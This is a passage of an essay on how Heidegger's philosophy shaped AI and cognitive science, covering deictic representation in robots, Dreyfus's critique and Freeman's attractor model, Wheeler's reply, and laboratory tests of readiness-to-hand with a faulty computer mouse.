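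Lifeworld analysis suggests another explanation. Agre and Horswill thought deictic representation made sense because people keep things where they will need them, as when a flashlight's owner always puts it back in the car. Finney and colleagues' agents had no such customs to rely on, and neither an upbringing nor a programmer had given them habits of looking. The representation may have failed because it lacked the familiar surroundings that were supposed to support it. This explanation comes after the fact, but someone could test it by giving the learner a fixed habit, such as returning its focus to the green block after each move.

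Finney and colleagues cited Agre and Chapman for the word "deictic" but cited no philosophers. They suggested, among other things, that the agent learn a model of how the world changes, including the parts it can't see. Pengi had worked without a world model, but such a model now appeared to be a promising way to make deictic representation learnable.

They also suggested describing the relations among objects directly, perhaps with deictic names for individual objects. Related research seeks policies that solve every problem of a certain kind, such as any arrangement of blocks. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) describes how to train them.

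### Deictic pictures for a robot arm

Deictic representation worked better in a robot that did not have to remember where it was looking. Platt, Kohler and Gualtieri (2018), in *Deictic Image Mapping*, wanted a robot that could learn to put a peg in one hole and then do the same with a hole in a different position. They represented each possible movement by a small picture, cropping the camera's view around where the hand would end up and rotating it to match the hand's orientation. Holes in different positions then produce the same picture, so what the robot learns about one applies to the others.

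In a simulated task, the robot had to pick up one block and align it with another. It could pick or place at 841 positions and 16 angles, so it had 26,912 possible actions (2 × 841 × 16). Platt and colleagues trained it in eight stages of increasing difficulty, which took about an hour and a half on a desktop computer. They stopped training a standard learner after the fourth stage because its reward had fallen almost to zero.

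They then used policies trained in simulation to control a real robot arm. It stacked four cubes in 84 percent of 50 trials and dropped a cube into an unfamiliar mug in 94 percent of 50 trials. A conventional motion planner computed the hand's path to each position.

Platt and colleagues also proved that the best policy based on these pictures is the best policy for the original problem, if the pictures contain everything that affects the reward and the state of the gripper. The proof uses a condition much like Agre and Horswill's definition of a reduction, with probabilities added. But Platt and colleagues took the condition from Ravindran's 2004 dissertation on reinforcement learning, so similar mathematics was available without the concept of lifeworlds.

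These engineers cited Whitehead and Ballard, as well as Ballard's later psychological research, but not Agre, Chapman or any philosopher. Whitehead and Ballard had cited Agre and Chapman, and Agre had acknowledged Heidegger. The engineers adopted a technique descended from Agre's because it solved their problem, which is better evidence that practice changed than a respectful citation of *Being and Time* would be.

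This robotics work is weaker evidence for Heidegger's influence, because much of what he contributed had dropped out. His account of equipment bears on the functional part of deictic representation, an object's role in the activity. The robot's pictures keep only the indexical part, because they show what surrounds the place where the hand will go but not what anything is for. Robot engineers also had good reasons to describe a movement relative to an object without any theory of everyday life. The word "deictic" soon became optional too. Wang, Kohler and Platt (2020) also trained robots to build with blocks, but in *Policy learning in SE(3) action spaces* they summarized their method as a "spatial action representation".

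### Pointing and remembering in current robots

In recent robotics, "deictic" can simply mean pointing. *DeicticVLA* (Yanagida, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) adds pointing to a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and verbal instructions into movements. Such models often choose the wrong object when several look alike, so the user can click on an object in the robot's view, and another program outlines it and follows it as it moves. With objects from unfamiliar categories, the robot succeeded every time when users clicked, but only 16.7 percent of the time when they used words alone.

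Yanagida and colleagues classify each outlined object as the target to pick up, the goal to put it on, or a reference object for phrases such as "the tea next to this". These roles resemble Agre's functional part, but none of the four designs they compared gives the network the role labels. The network has to infer the roles from the instruction, the scene and its training. Another difference is that a person does the pointing, whereas Pengi placed its own markers. Yanagida and colleagues explain the idea by how people say "this" and point, and it needs no further philosophical support.

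Other recent systems keep the kind of object records that Agre wanted to avoid. *Agentic Scene Policies* (2025) describes a robot that stores each object's three-dimensional shape, visual features and cropped images. *Object-Centric Representations Improve Policy Generalization in Robot Manipulation* (2025) compared seven ways of encoding images and found that dividing a scene into objects helped robots cope with distracting objects and new lighting. These representations distinguish objects without defining them by their roles in a task.

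*Do Agentic Policies Need to Look at Every Step?* (2026) found that robots completed more manipulation tasks when they maintained an explicit geometric model than when they interpreted the scene afresh at every step. They also made far fewer queries to the model that interpreted the images. Toast needed almost no computation to look again, because the simulation supplied the state of every egg, but a robot that has to consult a large neural network each time can do better by remembering. Agre and Horswill could accept this result because they insisted on analyzing an agent's activity before choosing its machinery. The result is evidence against treating Heidegger's description of skilled people as a reason to build robots without world models.

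## Dreyfus in 2007: the demand for a more Heideggerian AI

The engineers who used deictic pictures to guide a robot arm did not ask whether their robot was faithful to Heidegger, but Hubert Dreyfus thought the question decisive. He had spent decades explaining why conventional AI would fail. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) examined the work of people who had tried to do better with Heidegger's help or in his spirit, and concluded that they had not been Heideggerian enough.

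The paper reviews *Reconstructing the Cognitive World* (2005), in which the philosopher Michael Wheeler argued that a Heideggerian science of the mind was already emerging in laboratories. Wheeler had complained that Dreyfus made only negative predictions. Dreyfus agreed that it was time for a positive account but thought Wheeler was looking for it in the wrong place.

Dreyfus also recalled that in March 1986 the new director of MIT's AI Laboratory allowed graduate students to invite him to give a talk on why AI researchers should study *Being and Time*. He wrote that Pengi grew out of this talk and the discussion that followed. They can only partly explain Pengi, since Agre's notebooks and his idea of a running argument came earlier.

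### The frame problem as the test

Dreyfus and Wheeler agreed that a proposed design should either solve the frame problem, in the broad sense of finding what is relevant without checking everything, or show why the problem does not arise. Engineers who have never read Heidegger also want programs that can find what is relevant this way, so they have a reason to accept this test.

To illustrate the difficulty, Dreyfus used Marvin Minsky's proposal to give programs "frames", descriptions of typical situations that list what normally matters in each. A birthday-party frame would let a program take a wrapped package for a present. But the program has to recognize that the situation is a birthday party before it can use this frame. If it needs another frame for that, it needs yet another to select that one, and so on. Dreyfus's own solution avoids this regress by having something other than a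 frame recognize the situation.

Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, considered the objection that people do not solve the frame problem either. On Herbert Simon's view, they get by with shortcuts, such as ignoring most of what they know. Wheeler replied that a shortcut helps only if it keeps the relevant facts and leaves out the irrelevant ones. If people have to judge when to use it, they face the frame problem again, and if they use it regardless of the situation, its success is hard to explain.

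For Dreyfus, a system passes the test if it responds directly to what is relevant. He took the details from Merleau-Ponty as well as Heidegger. When someone has learned their way around a city, experience has changed how a corner looks to them. It now invites a left turn, so they don't look up stored facts to decide where to go. Dreyfus called this invitation a solicitation. The person's response turns out well or badly, which changes how the corner will look next time. Merleau-Ponty called this loop the intentional arc.

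A teacher in a classroom ignores the chalk dust in the corners but pays attention to the chalk marks on the blackboard. If the room gets too warm, the teacher feels drawn to open the windows, and takes for granted that writing "open windows" on the board will not open them. When something changes, the teacher assumes everything else has stayed the same, except for what experience suggests might have changed too.

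People also move from one activity to another. Rietveld, who discussed the dispute between Dreyfus and Wheeler, gave the example of someone typing at a laptop who now and then reaches for an apple without thinking about it. Dreyfus explained these shifts by saying that other familiar situations remain at the edge of experience and can draw a person's attention.

These examples describe what a machine would have to do, but Dreyfus set no task or passing score. His test is therefore easier to use for rejecting a design than for showing that one has succeeded.

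### His verdicts on Brooks, Agre and Wheeler

Dreyfus called Rodney Brooks's robots an important advance because they consulted their sensors instead of an internal model of the world. But the robots responded only to fixed features of their surroundings and did not learn. Because the features relevant to them never changed, Dreyfus thought Brooks had avoided the frame problem rather than solved it.

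He was harsher about Cog, a humanoid robot that Brooks and the philosopher Daniel Dennett had expected to speak, handle objects and explore. According to Dreyfus, Cog achieved none of its goals and ended up in a museum. Dennett told him that the project had lacked graduate students and progressed more slowly than expected. Dreyfus objected that nobody had published an account of which assumptions were mistaken. Agre had wanted researchers to examine their failures in this way.

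Dreyfus credited Agre with correcting his reading of Heidegger. He had thought of the ready-to-hand as a class of objects, equipment such as hammers. After rereading Agre's book, he decided that Heidegger meant something more basic, "not a *what* but a *for-what*". A hammer lying in a drawer is equipment, but nobody is drawn to hammer with it. In support, Dreyfus cited a 1925 lecture course in which Heidegger said that people first encounter the "for writing" or the "for going in and out". Someone absorbed in leaving a room goes out without experiencing the door at all, let alone as a door.

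Pengi came close to this because it responded to bees and ice cubes only through their roles. Dreyfus objected that it then turned those roles back into objects with functions. An ice cube had a fixed function, the programmers had defined in advance when that function was relevant, and a rule determined the response. He argued that real solicitations call for a flexible response, and that the person responding feels the situation getting better or worse. He wrote of Pengi, "No skill is involved and no learning takes place," and called Agre's Heideggerian AI a dead end.

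The complaint about learning is fair, and Chapman had already made it. "Dead end" is too strong, since other researchers had by then built programs that learned using deictic representations. The complaint that Pengi did not feel drawn to act is harder for an engineer to use, because Dreyfus does not say what a program with that feeling would do differently, apart from learning and responding flexibly.

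Wheeler's proposal relied on action-oriented representations, which describe the world in terms of what the agent can do, such as "steer away from that region". Dreyfus regarded this as a return to the kind of AI that Brooks had left behind. A system with a stock of representations still has to work out which of them matter now, even if they are about action. At the end of his book, Wheeler had asked readers to "give some credence" to his informed intuitions about how the frame problem might be solved, and Dreyfus pointed out that this was not a solution.

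### A rabbit's sense of smell

Dreyfus found what he was looking for in the research of Walter Freeman, a neurobiologist at Berkeley, where Dreyfus also taught. In *The Physiology of Perception*, Freeman (1991) described how his group trained animals, often rabbits, to recognize several odors and respond to them, for instance by licking in expectation of water. Before training, the researchers placed 60 to 64 electrodes, half a millimeter apart, on the olfactory bulb, the part of the brain that receives signals from the nose. Each electrode picked up the combined activity of thousands of neurons.

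When an animal inhaled a familiar scent, the irregular waves from all the electrodes briefly became more orderly and took on a common shape. That shape differed with every sniff, but for a given odor the pattern of tall and shallow waves across the bulb stayed the same. Freeman's group plotted these heights as a kind of contour map, and each odor had its own. When the researchers changed the reward that went with an odor, its map changed markedly. So the map depended on what the smell meant to the animal as well as on the chemical.

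Freeman attributed this to changes in the connections between neurons. When neurons in the bulb are active together and a reward follows, the connections between them grow stronger, and the neurons become a cell assembly, in which exciting a few members quickly excites the rest. This helps explain how a rabbit recognizes a smell even though each sniff stimulates different receptors. Hunger and fear also make the neurons more responsive. The two effects multiply, so doubling both the sensitivity of the connections and the neurons' readiness to fire would make the response four times as strong.

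Dreyfus described the result in terms of attractors. An attractor is a state that a system tends toward, as a ball released anywhere on the side of a bowl rolls toward the bottom. The starting points that lead to an attractor form its basin. In Freeman's model, the olfactory bulb acquires a new basin for each class of smells that becomes important to the animal.

| Stage | What happens in the rabbit | What Dreyfus compared it with |
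|---|---|---|
| Need | Hunger makes the neurons more responsive, and the rabbit sniffs around | Looking for a way to improve one's situation |
| Sniff | A few receptors send signals, which set off activity across the whole bulb | Physical input that has no meaning yet |
| Recognition | The bulb moves toward the attractor that past experience has formed for this kind of smell | Perceiving a carrot directly as something to eat |
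| Action | The pattern helps guide movement, and if things go badly the brain shifts to another attractor | Moving to relieve a sense that something is not right |
| Learning | Success strengthens connections, and a new attractor slightly alters all the others | The intentional arc |
| Return to readiness | The burst ends as the rabbit breathes out, and the bulb goes back to irregular activity until the next sniff | Remaining open to other situations |

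Dreyfus thought this avoided the regress of frames because the rabbit has no list of stored facts to search. The smell puts the bulb into a state that already reflects the animal's history with carrots, and the original signal is then no longer needed. The return to readiness mattered to him because an animal that stayed in one basin could not notice that something else had become relevant. Freeman held that the whole set of attractors collapses and forms again with every sniff. The shifts between attractors are distinct events that a digital computer can simulate, so Dreyfus could present Freeman's model as a possible basis for AI.

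Freeman's recordings are good evidence that what a smell means to an animal affects even an early stage of perception, but much weaker evidence about relevance in general. The researchers chose the odors and the rewards, and the rabbits learned a handful of associations. A person who hears that a jockey has just quarreled with a horse's owner can see that this might affect the race, even if nothing similar has come up before. Dreyfus wrote that, in light of Freeman's model, this ability "no longer seems a mystery", but his claim is hardly better supported than the informed intuitions he criticized Wheeler for.

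It is also debatable whether the model does without representations. Freeman wrote of the "amplitude map representing a given odorant", though he may have meant that it represents the odor to a scientist. Skarda and Freeman had earlier suggested, in *How brains make chaos in order to make sense of the world* (1987), that the brain may use computational mechanisms like those in artificial neural networks. In *Heideggerian AI* (2008), Leidlmair asked whether Freeman's talk of chaotic attractors was more than a metaphor, since mathematicians define the term exactly.

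Dreyfus acknowledged in his notes that Freeman could not say in detail how stronger connections produce an attractor. He also thought the model could not explain on its own how a rabbit that has recognized a carrot gets to it and eats it. He proposed adding a form of reinforcement learning, in which the brain learns how much reward to expect and changes course if the expectation falls. Many engineers would call a learned estimate of future reward a representation.

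### Robots and an electronic nose

Freeman and his colleagues turned the model into a family of neural networks called K sets. The simplest unit imitates the response of a group of neurons. Larger sets connect groups that excite and inhibit one another, and one of these, KIII, imitates a whole sensory system. KIV combines several KIII sets so that a robot can use different senses to choose an action.

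Engineers used KIII as a classifier. In *Application of biologically modeled chaotic neural network to pattern recognition*, Fu, Yang and colleagues connected it to gas sensors, and it distinguished three chemical compounds well over a wide range of concentrations after only a few training samples. According to *Learning environmental clues in the KIV model of the cortico-hippocampal formation*, KIII also compared favorably with statistical methods and ordinary neural networks when the data were noisy. But the frame problem hardly arises when a system sorts samples into classes that an experimenter has chosen.

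KIV was a more relevant trial because it had to act. In an article for NASA, Laufenberg described a robot called EMMA that used KIV to learn an effective path to a goal and to give less weight to irrelevant signals. The researchers hoped to put the system on a Mars rover. *Intentional Control for Planetary Rover SRR2K*, by Kozma, Huntsberger and colleagues, including Freeman, reports their later test of it on a real prototype at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

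The rover weighed 7 kilograms and drove on sand and rocks in an indoor area about 5 meters across. At each step, the system received ten numbers summarizing the camera image, twelve summarizing the rover's motion and tilt, and the angle to its goal. It could turn 45 degrees left, turn 45 degrees right or move forward 25 centimeters. During training, the rover explored at random. Moving toward the goal strengthened connections in one part of the network, and a rough ride weakened connections in another, so the network learned to associate the look of rocks with a rough ride. The researchers then recorded the network's activity for correct moves. In the tests, the system chose the move whose recorded pattern best matched the network's current activity.

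The team ran 32 experiments over a few weeks, and the rover avoided obstacles while heading for a goal. Each new decision took 30 to 40 seconds, including the time to move. Kozma and colleagues described the work as a demonstration of feasibility and left detailed evaluation for later.

Unlike Pengi, the rover learned from experience, but its designers had decided which measurements it received, which moves it could make and what counted as success. Dreyfus had rejected Pengi partly because its programmers had likewise settled beforehand what could be relevant. The researchers also described the system in terms he would have disliked, writing that KIV "creates an internal model of its environment" and including making hypotheses and plans among the features of intelligent behavior. Freeman's model, as built with his help, broke less clearly with representation than Dreyfus had hoped.

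### Wheeler's defense of representations

Wheeler accepted Dreyfus's test but denied that every representation fails it. He also thought Dreyfus needed to give scientists a mechanism. Even if people always find themselves already in a meaningful situation, as Heidegger held, a scientist still wants to know what sort of machine could be in that position.

Wheeler's simplest example was Barbara Webb's robot model of a female cricket finding a mate. The cricket's eardrum vibrates more on the side nearer to a singing male, and she turns that way. Two of her neurons respond only to the rhythm of the male's song, so she does not respond to other sounds. She never has to identify a sound and then decide whether it matters because, as Wheeler put it, the mechanism brings its context along with it.

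This mechanism needs no representations, but Wheeler argued that other mechanisms can use representations without running into the frame problem. Nicolas Franceschini and colleagues had built a robot that moved toward a light while avoiding obstacles. Its vision was modeled partly on a fly's eye and worked only when the robot moved. After each short movement, the robot made a temporary map of the directions in which it had detected obstacles, then combined the map with the direction of the light to choose its next heading. The map showed only which directions to avoid, relative to the robot, and did not record what the obstacles were, their shape or their absolute position.

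Wheeler also defended this as an interpretation of Heidegger. He thought that in a breakdown, such as a flat tire, people do represent things, but in terms of the task at hand.

Wheeler has the stronger argument about Franceschini's robot. Dreyfus's objection applies to a system that must choose among many stored representations, but this robot makes a new map for each move, so it has nothing to choose among. Salay reached a similar conclusion in *Why Dreyfus' Frame Problem Argument Cannot Justify Anti-Representational AI*, that Dreyfus's argument counts only against disembodied models of thinking. However, the robot avoids the problem because it has only one task.

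Wheeler recognized this, and split the frame problem in two. Mechanisms like the cricket's can explain how an agent acts well within one context, but not how it copes with an open-ended supply of new ones. To explain this, he looked to systems whose many parts continually change one another's roles. He cited GasNets, neural networks in which simulated gases spread and alter how the units respond. Researchers had used them to control robots in simple tasks, such as finding a target. Wheeler admitted that the evidence was "far from decisive", and simple tasks in one setting show little about moving between settings.

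He considered Freeman's model another example of such a system and agreed with Dreyfus that it worked without representations. He also conceded that he had paid too little attention to what Dreyfus called background coping, the general familiarity with the world that makes particular skills possible. They still disagreed about whether acting within a familiar context also requires a system like Freeman's. Neither had a machine that could handle an open-ended range of contexts, so they could not settle the question by experiment.

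### Whether anyone can program what Heidegger described

Wheeler and Dreyfus both assumed that a better mechanism could bring AI closer to Heidegger, but Jethro Masís doubts this. His paper on Agre first appeared in 2014, before large language models existed, though he posted it to the preprint server arXiv in December 2025.

Masís relies on Heidegger's distinction between the ontic and the ontological. Ontic facts are facts about particular things, such as a hammer's weight or the state of a circuit. Ontological questions are about what it is for something to be a hammer or a person. Programming deals only with ontic matters, so Masís thinks it cannot capture how people partly make themselves what they are. He adds that anything a person could program would not be ontological.

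This last step makes the objection impossible to refute, because whatever a programmer builds will be a mechanism, and so ontic by definition. Vera and Simon's definition of a symbol had much the same effect. Masís's argument also seems to prove too much. A brain is a physical mechanism too, and a neuroscientist can describe it without mentioning existence, yet people with brains exist in the way Heidegger described. A description of a machine's parts may likewise leave out something that is true of the machine.

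Masís is more convincing when he says that Heidegger's ideas lose something when applied to AI. Agre and others drew on selected parts of the first half of *Being and Time*, where Heidegger intended his account of everyday activity as only a first step. Leidlmair made a related criticism of Dreyfus. If a dog and a person are given imitation meat that tastes and nourishes exactly like real meat, both will take it for meat, but the person can learn that it is made from plants and correct the belief. In Freeman's model, real and imitation meat would lead to the same attractor, so the model cannot distinguish a belief that works from one that is true. Leidlmair called the result "Animal AI" at best. Dreyfus had anticipated part of this criticism, writing in a note that he was leaving specifically human meaning aside to concentrate on what people share with animals.

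### Fidelity to Heidegger as a measure of success

Anyone who judges a machine by its fidelity to Heidegger has to know what Heidegger meant. Dreyfus changed his mind about the ready-to-hand in the same paper in which he found Agre insufficiently Heideggerian. Wheeler thought that Heidegger left room for representations in practical problem solving, and Dreyfus called this a misreading. Some philosophers reject the whole project. Matthew Ratcliffe argued that Heidegger's philosophy is incompatible with the scientific outlook that such a project presupposes, and Wheeler answered him and several others in *Naturalizing Dasein and other (Alleged) Heresies*. Engineers cannot wait for these disputes to end, and the outcome would not change how well a robot works.

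Fidelity is a reasonable standard for someone who claims to have put Heidegger's philosophy into a program. Dreyfus went further and claimed in his title that more of Heidegger would fix what had gone wrong. The frame problem provides a reason that engineers can check, since a program that cannot tell what is relevant fails whatever they think of *Being and Time*. Here Dreyfus connected a philosophical criticism to a technical difficulty, as Agre had hoped philosophers and engineers would.

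Dreyfus was less consistent when Freeman's science and the philosophy disagreed. Merleau-Ponty had described skilled action as moving toward an equilibrium, but in Freeman's model the brain never comes to rest. Dreyfus said that Merleau-Ponty's followers should be happy to improve their description, so he let the science correct the philosophy. But Freeman also held that the brain forms expectations of what it is about to sense, which Dreyfus suspected was "bad phenomenology leading to dubious neuro-speculation". Here he used a description of experience to overrule Freeman's account of a mechanism, which is close to the exogenous authority that Agre warned against. People may act without noticing any expectations even though their brains constantly make predictions.

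Things matter to people because of their needs, bodies and upbringing, so Dreyfus concluded that a program would need a detailed model of a body much like ours, with its desires, pains and cultural background. He saw no chance of anyone building this. Sharkey (2023), in *Dreyfus on AI*, noted that the obstacle is more one of time and labor than of principle, and thought Dreyfus had conceded too much to brain models by neglecting consciousness. By contrast, the sociologist Harry Collins (2008), in *Response to Selinger on Dreyfus*, argued that a machine would need only a minimal body to pass a well-designed test of conversation, but would have to become part of human social life.

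Collins has since turned out to be closer to right in this dispute, at least about conversation. Language models have no body and no model of one, and they learned mostly from what people have written. Yet they can usually explain why a bettor might care that a jockey has quarreled with the horse's owner.

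## Testing readiness-to-hand in the laboratory, and philosophy as a constraint

Dreyfus and Wheeler disagreed about machines, but both trusted Heidegger's description of people using tools. Support for that description had come mostly from readers who recognized their own experience in it, and not every reader does. In *A Demonstration of the Transition from Ready-to-Hand to Unready-to-Hand*, Dotov, Nie and Chemero (2010) reported finding no laboratory work on Heidegger when they searched PsycINFO, a database of psychological research, in December 2009. They ran two experiments of their own, using a computer mouse that briefly stopped working properly.

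They pointed out that Dreyfus's argument against AI depends on Heidegger being right about people. But even if Heidegger was right, a machine might succeed in some other way, so the experiments are more relevant to designing tools for people than to building intelligent programs.

### Three seconds of trouble

In each one-minute trial, the player used the mouse to move a green dot, and a blue dot moved away from it. The player tried to keep the blue dot near the center of the screen while counting backward aloud by threes. The blue dot moved away faster the farther it got from the green one, so the game was hard in the same way as balancing a pole on a fingertip.

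About halfway through, the green dot jumped at random for three seconds around the place where the mouse should have put it, and then the mouse worked normally again. Dotov and colleagues had adjusted this fault in pilot trials so that the game became difficult but not impossible. They wanted the mouse to become what they called unready-to-hand, like a hammer that has become awkward to use. They thought a mouse that had stopped responding altogether would be present-at-hand.

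In the first experiment, six students each played six trials with a motion-tracking marker strapped to one finger. The researchers looked for 1/f noise in the hand's movements. In 1/f noise, slow fluctuations are stronger than fast ones (halving the frequency doubles the power), and each value is weakly related to values from much earlier. In white noise, such as a series of coin tosses, each value is independent of the ones before it.

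To measure this, the researchers took the hand's sideways acceleration, added it up over time and cut the resulting curve into windows of *n* samples. They fitted a straight line to each window and calculated F(*n*), the typical distance between the curve and the line. Repeating this with longer windows gave an exponent, α:

F(*n*) ∝ *n*^α

For white noise α is 0.5, so making the windows four times as long doubles F(*n*). For 1/f noise α is 1, and F(*n*) becomes four times as large.

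The second experiment used the counting to measure attention. The fault lasted six seconds this time. Thirteen students took part, but the researchers left out two who lost control of the blue dot and two who forgot to start counting again after the fault. The last row of the table comes from *Readiness-to-hand, extended cognition, and multifractality* (Nie, Dotov and Chemero, 2011), which reanalyzed the first experiment.

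| Measure | Before the fault | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| α for hand movement (6 people) | Above 0.5 | Lower, and only just distinguishable from 0.5 | Back to its earlier level |
| Counting rate (9 people) | Normal | Close to zero | Back to its earlier level |
| Spread of exponents (6 people) | 0.236 | 0.202 | 0.199 |

Dotov and colleagues had predicted that the 1/f pattern would disappear during the fault, but it only weakened. They argued that this fits Heidegger's account, in which a faulty tool is still a tool. They were right about Heidegger, but they made the argument after seeing the result, and they would surely have counted a complete disappearance as confirmation too.

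Both effects also have a simpler explanation. The fault made the green dot jump at random, so a player correcting for the jumps would move more randomly, however the player experienced the mouse. A harder game also leaves less attention for arithmetic. A further experiment could check this explanation by keeping the mouse working normally and making the blue dot jump instead. If α and the counting rate fell just as far, the original results would show an effect of difficulty and nothing specific to tools.

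### From noise to a shared system

Dotov and colleagues also wanted to show that the working mouse had become part of the player's cognitive system. This is the hypothesis of extended cognition, that thinking sometimes includes things outside the body. They took 1/f noise as a sign of an interaction-dominant system, in which the parts continually change one another's behavior. In a component-dominant system, by contrast, each part has a fixed job. They reasoned that if 1/f noise appears where the hand meets the mouse, the two belong to one interaction-dominant system.

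A year later, Nie and colleagues acknowledged that others had shown component-dominant systems can also produce 1/f noise, so they reanalyzed the recordings for multifractality. A single exponent describes a signal whose small and large fluctuations grow with window length in the same way. A multifractal signal needs a range of exponents, and Nie and colleagues considered a wide range better evidence of interaction.

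The range narrowed by about 14 percent during the fault, as Nie and colleagues expected, but it did not widen again afterward. By this measure, a repaired mouse was no more ready-to-hand than a faulty one. They suggested that the fault had been taxing. They found no significant change from the first trial to the sixth, which counts against fatigue over the whole session. But every test trial contained a fault, so they could not rule out that the range narrows during any one-minute game.

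The original team's later experiments provide better evidence. Dotov, Nie and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive and movement measures reflect the transition to presence-at-hand*, made the fault stronger. Players steered worse but remembered more about features irrelevant to the task, and the team found the same result in a second experiment. Difficulty alone doesn't easily explain this, because a busier player should notice less that is irrelevant. The movement measures again suggested that the mouse had become less integrated with the player.

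### A measure for designers?

Designers would like to detect readiness-to-hand without interrupting people to ask about it. In *Multifractal Mice*, Bennett, Roudaut and Metatla (2022) set out to measure several dimensions of it through hand movement. The approach is attractive because, according to Bennett's research page, *Dynamical Measures of Control*, the analysis often needs only the input that a keyboard, mouse or game controller already provides. Bennett has also studied multifractality as a sign of fatigue in typing and is now applying such measures to video games. A program that detected fatigue or frustration this way could adapt to its user.

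To use multifractality this way, a designer has to know whether a higher number is better, and the research does not give a consistent answer. Pratviel, Deschodt-Arsac and colleagues (2022), in *Tool Embodiment Is Reflected in Movement Multifractal Nonlinearity*, had 74 students play a version of the herding game with three sheep and no fault. About half used a mouse, and the others moved the cursor with their hand, which cameras tracked using markers on a glove. The two groups scored about equally well, but multifractality was greater with the mouse. Pratviel and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that adding a tool adds interactions. But people hardly ever notice their own hands while using them, so if greater multifractality meant greater readiness-to-hand, it should have been at least as great with the hand as with the mouse.

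In *Empirical Evidence for Extended Cognitive Systems*, Favela, Amon and colleagues (2021) studied 19 blindfolded people who used a rod or a vibrating distance sensor to judge whether they could walk through a gap. The participants' movements had the statistical structure that the researchers expected of a single, well-functioning system. But the researchers noted that other studies have linked both more and less multifractal variation to poor health and performance.

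The result also depends on what researchers record. In Sanches de Oliveira, Riehm and Annand's *Bee-ing In the World*, ten students in virtual-reality headsets tried to keep looking at a buzzing bee. The researchers made the bee invisible, then removed the directional cues from its sound, and later restored both. They calculated an exponent similar to α from the angle between each student's gaze and the bee. The exponent rose from 0.33 to 0.52 and then 0.68 as the students lost information, and fell again as they regained it, whereas in the mouse experiment disruption had made the exponent fall.

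Sanches de Oliveira and colleagues concluded that people who lose track of the bee, or whose mouse fails, remain engaged in the task by exploring, and that their movements make sense as attempts to find out what is wrong. The group preferred Merleau-Ponty's philosophy to Heidegger's as a basis for experiments because it also covers perception without tools.

It is also unclear how much such patterns reveal about attention. *Temporal structure in sensorimotor variability is a reliable trait*, an analysis of reaction times from 526 people in 11 tasks, found that the patterns were unrelated to measures of attentional state. But *Human movement patterns predict task-unrelated thought* (Wong, Charles and colleagues, 2026) linked movement patterns to mind wandering. For now, a designer who wants to know where users' attention is would do better to give them a second task, such as counting.

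### Whether this is what Heidegger meant

A Heidegger scholar could accept all these results and still deny that they concern readiness-to-hand. *The Embodiment of Objects* extends Heidegger's point about the hammer to a pan, which is a pan only as part of a kind of cooking, along with oil, fire, food and the cook's abilities. A recording of the cook's wrist contains almost none of this. The herding game also had little place in the students' lives, though those in the first experiment earned course credit for playing it.

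The same difficulty arises with breakdown. *Coming out as an autistic researcher*, a first-person account of academic writing, says that a broken hammer has lost the connections to other things through which people experience it as ready for hammering. The paper contrasts this kind of description, which is given from within experience, with psychological experiments, which describe experience from outside.

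Dotov and colleagues agreed that Heidegger's philosophy is not a psychological theory and that nobody can test it directly, so they derived predictions from it and tested those. But they wrote that they had demonstrated the transition he described, which is too strong a claim for an indirect test. Their results also can't show that Heidegger was right that readiness-to-hand is a more basic way of being than presence-at-hand.

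But a measurement can be evidence for something without being the same thing. A thermometer reading is not the feeling of a fever, yet doctors rely on it because they have compared readings with patients' conditions many times. Researchers have not checked the patterns in hand movement nearly as thoroughly. To do so, they would have to ask people what they noticed while using many different tools and compare the answers with recordings of their movements. The 2010 experiments tracked attention only indirectly, through the counting task.

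### Constraints in both directions

In a 1996 article on what he called neurophenomenology, Francisco Varela, a Chilean biologist who had worked with Maturana, proposed a way to make such comparisons. He thought careful descriptions of experience and scientific accounts of the brain should constrain each other. Researchers can use a description to decide which differences to look for in a recording, and people can re-examine their experience in light of a recording and notice something they had missed. Varela's group later tried this with people waiting for a three-dimensional image to emerge from a pattern of dots. The participants learned to describe how ready they had felt, and the researchers used these descriptions to sort the recordings of brain activity. Without the descriptions, the researchers would probably have treated the differences between recordings as noise and averaged them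 out.

Varela's method requires participants to practice describing their experience. In 2003, the philosopher Shaun Gallagher described how to build a distinction from phenomenology into the experiment instead. For example, if someone pushes my arm, I feel that the arm is mine but not that I am moving it. An experimenter can separate these two feelings by having people watch a moving dot that either they or someone else controls. The participants need no training because the distinction is in the design. Gallagher called this front-loading phenomenology, and Dotov and colleagues mentioned it as a precedent for their approach.

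Gallagher meant such experiments to test the distinctions as well as use them. They can test a distinction only if the researchers decide beforehand what result would count against it. Dotov and colleagues did predict that 1/f noise would disappear, but when it only weakened, they found a reading of Heidegger that fitted. If the philosophy can fit either result, neither it nor the science constrains the other.

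Wheeler added a general rule, the Muggle constraint, named after the people without magic in the Harry Potter books. An explanation may appeal only to entities, states and processes that are not magical. This leaves scientists free to choose almost any mechanism, but philosophers would have to change an account of skill that required something no physical process could do. Wheeler also held that a clash with well-supported science gives philosophers a reason to reconsider their claims.

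Some apparent conflicts disappear once people distinguish what a person experiences from the mechanism behind it. Dreyfus, for example, endorsed Freeman's model of the brain but doubted its claim about expectations. However, a carpenter's brain could form expectations without the carpenter noticing them.

### Designing a mouse that guesses

Suppose a company is designing a mouse that guesses which button the user is heading for and pulls the pointer toward it. The software needs a model of what is on the screen and an estimate of what the user wants. A designer who treats Heidegger as an authority might reject the idea at once, arguing that because skilled people act without consulting a model of their surroundings, their tools should not rely on one either.

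A designer who treats the philosophy as a constraint would instead set a requirement, such as that practiced users must be able to keep their attention on their work. The company could then use any software that meets it. The requirement also suggests a test. When the software guesses wrong, the pointer goes somewhere the hand did not send it, much as it did in Dotov and colleagues' experiments. The company could have people count backward while using the new mouse and an ordinary one, and vary how often the guesses are wrong. If counting slows noticeably once one guess in 20 is wrong, the software has to be more accurate than that or make fewer guesses.

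Suppose the new mouse passes the counting test, but a philosopher still objects to it. If Heidegger is the authority, the best interpreter of Heidegger decides, and the engineers can answer only by interpreting him themselves. If he supplies a constraint, the philosopher has to identify something the test missed. The philosopher might suspect, for example, that users no longer feel in control of the pointer. The company can then ask them, or see whether they turn the feature off. If users do feel less in control, the test was too narrow and the company should revise it. Otherwise, the philosopher should reconsider the objection.

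The experiments cannot show whether the requirement was good, because that depends on what the tool is for. The designers of The Coordinator deliberately interrupted people to make them think about what they were asking of one another. Someone designing the start switch for an industrial saw may also want the operator to stop and notice it, and nothing in *Being and Time* implies that this is a mistake.

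## Critical technical practice in machine learning

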